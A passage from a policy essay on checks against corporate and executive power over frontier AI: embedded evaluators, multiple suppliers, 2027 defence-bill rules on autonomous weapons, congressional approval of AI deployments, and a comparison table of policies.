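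The companies keep some control over what the public reads. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might explain how to steal a model or carry out an attack. But a company can easily mistake embarrassing information for confidential information, and readers can't judge what was removed because they can't see it.

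Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. However, bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, while METR can publish its findings.

A statute could combine these advantages by guaranteeing access and letting a judge settle disputes over redactions. It could also require that the unredacted report go to bipartisan congressional committees. That would do more for governance than sending it only to an executive agency, because the president would no longer be the only elected official who knew what the newest models could do. Evaluators inside a company still couldn't see what the armed forces did with a model on a classified network, so the Pentagon would need its own inspectors with similar access and a duty to report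 to Congress.

### Buying from several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one company. It is also one of the safeguards against coups that Forethought recommends.

But having several suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore a company's objections, as its quick deal with OpenAI showed. The policy therefore reduces companies' power but gives the military more freedom of action, unless Congress sets the limits that individual companies can't.

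A second contract is of limited use if nobody has tested the second model on the same tasks, as the slow replacement of Claude showed. Regular trials of a replacement would be a small burden compared with the disruption of 2026.

### Bills on military AI

Congress came closest to setting such limits in the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules in that draft. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it off. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses, and couldn't let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

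These rules would help investigators after an abuse, because targeting records would provide evidence they couldn't otherwise get from an obedient machine. But the rules wouldn't ban either use that Anthropic refused. The draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. The Pentagon's own budget request would cut two thirds from the office that would test the weapons, so the testing rule might have little effect.

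The draft would also create a single command for robotic and autonomous systems, responsible for training and doctrine. This could make safety rules more consistent, but it could also spread the same flaw or hidden loyalty through every service.

The main bills had reached these stages by early December:

- A bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons supplied most of the committee's AI rules. Parts of another, from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, are also in the draft.
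- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The committee left that ban out.
- Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. Neither has become law.
- The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, when the Senate's version was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

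On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. After the elections, a new text appeared from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, usually a sign that negotiators from both chambers have worked on a text. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one committee approved, so what is in the June draft may not become law. Any separate bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

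Democrats will then control both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The defence bill is a promising route because Congress passes one every year and overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021.

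### Approval by Congress before use

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a stronger check. Congress would list sensitive areas of government work and ban certain kinds of AI from them by default. To use AI there, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan covering the system, its permitted and prohibited uses, who could operate it, what changes they could make, and how others would oversee it. Congress would then vote on a law to allow that use.

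The plan is clever because it makes a ban the default. Normally Congress has to pass a law to stop a president, who can veto it. Under this plan, the president would need a new law before starting a banned use, so a divided Congress would leave the ban in place. Domestic surveillance and armed robots would be obvious candidates for the list of banned uses.

The plan would be slow in an emergency, and a president might claim that a new system fell outside the listed areas. Congress could reduce the second risk by forbidding agencies to spend money on unapproved uses and by letting a court decide what the list covers. It would also have to get the original ban past a veto. For a weapon that an enemy might use within weeks, a short emergency licence that expired unless Congress voted to extend it would be more realistic than a full debate.

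### Which measures reduce both dangers

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each policy works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Policy | Does it reduce private power? | Does it add to executive or military power? |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Yes, greatly, if the researchers stay | Yes, greatly, unless the president can't direct the new owner |
| A 5% shareholding | Hardly | A little, and it gives the government a reason to protect profits |
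| A golden share | Yes | Yes, usually for the president |
| Antitrust | Yes, over years | A little, since judges decide |
| Public computing | A little | Hardly, if regional bodies run it |
| Product liability | Somewhat | No |
| Power to block training and releases | Yes, greatly | Yes, though a fair process limits it |
| Waiting period for new models | Yes, by narrowing leads | Hardly, if the law fixes the terms |
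| Capability limits agreed by companies | Yes, unless the companies use them to coordinate | Yes, if government projects are exempt |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, by reducing secrecy | No, if they report to the public and Congress |
| Several suppliers | Yes | Yes, because the military can replace a company that refuses |
| Rules on military AI and surveillance | No | No, they reduce it |
| Approval by Congress before use | No | No, it reduces executive power |

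Very few policies reduce both dangers by themselves. Embedded evaluators could do so if Congress received their full reports and inspectors had the same access to military programmes. Waiting periods and capability limits could too, but only if they applied to everyone who trains a frontier model, including the government. Otherwise, they would slow companies while a military project continued.

Public ownership, golden shares and the power to block models reduce the danger of corporate concentration but increase the danger of military control. Blocking is the easiest of these to defend, because the government never takes possession of the model and a court can reverse the order. It would be safer still if the same law limited what the government may do with AI. An official could then still threaten to block a company's next model to get lower prices or faster delivery, but couldn't lawfully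 demand help with mass surveillance.

Passing the power to block and the limits on the president together matters because the limits are much harder to enact. A president can expand executive control with an order, a contract term or a letter, as happened several times in 2026, but limits on the president need that president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If Congress passes the power to block first, it gives up the concession most likely to get the limits signed.
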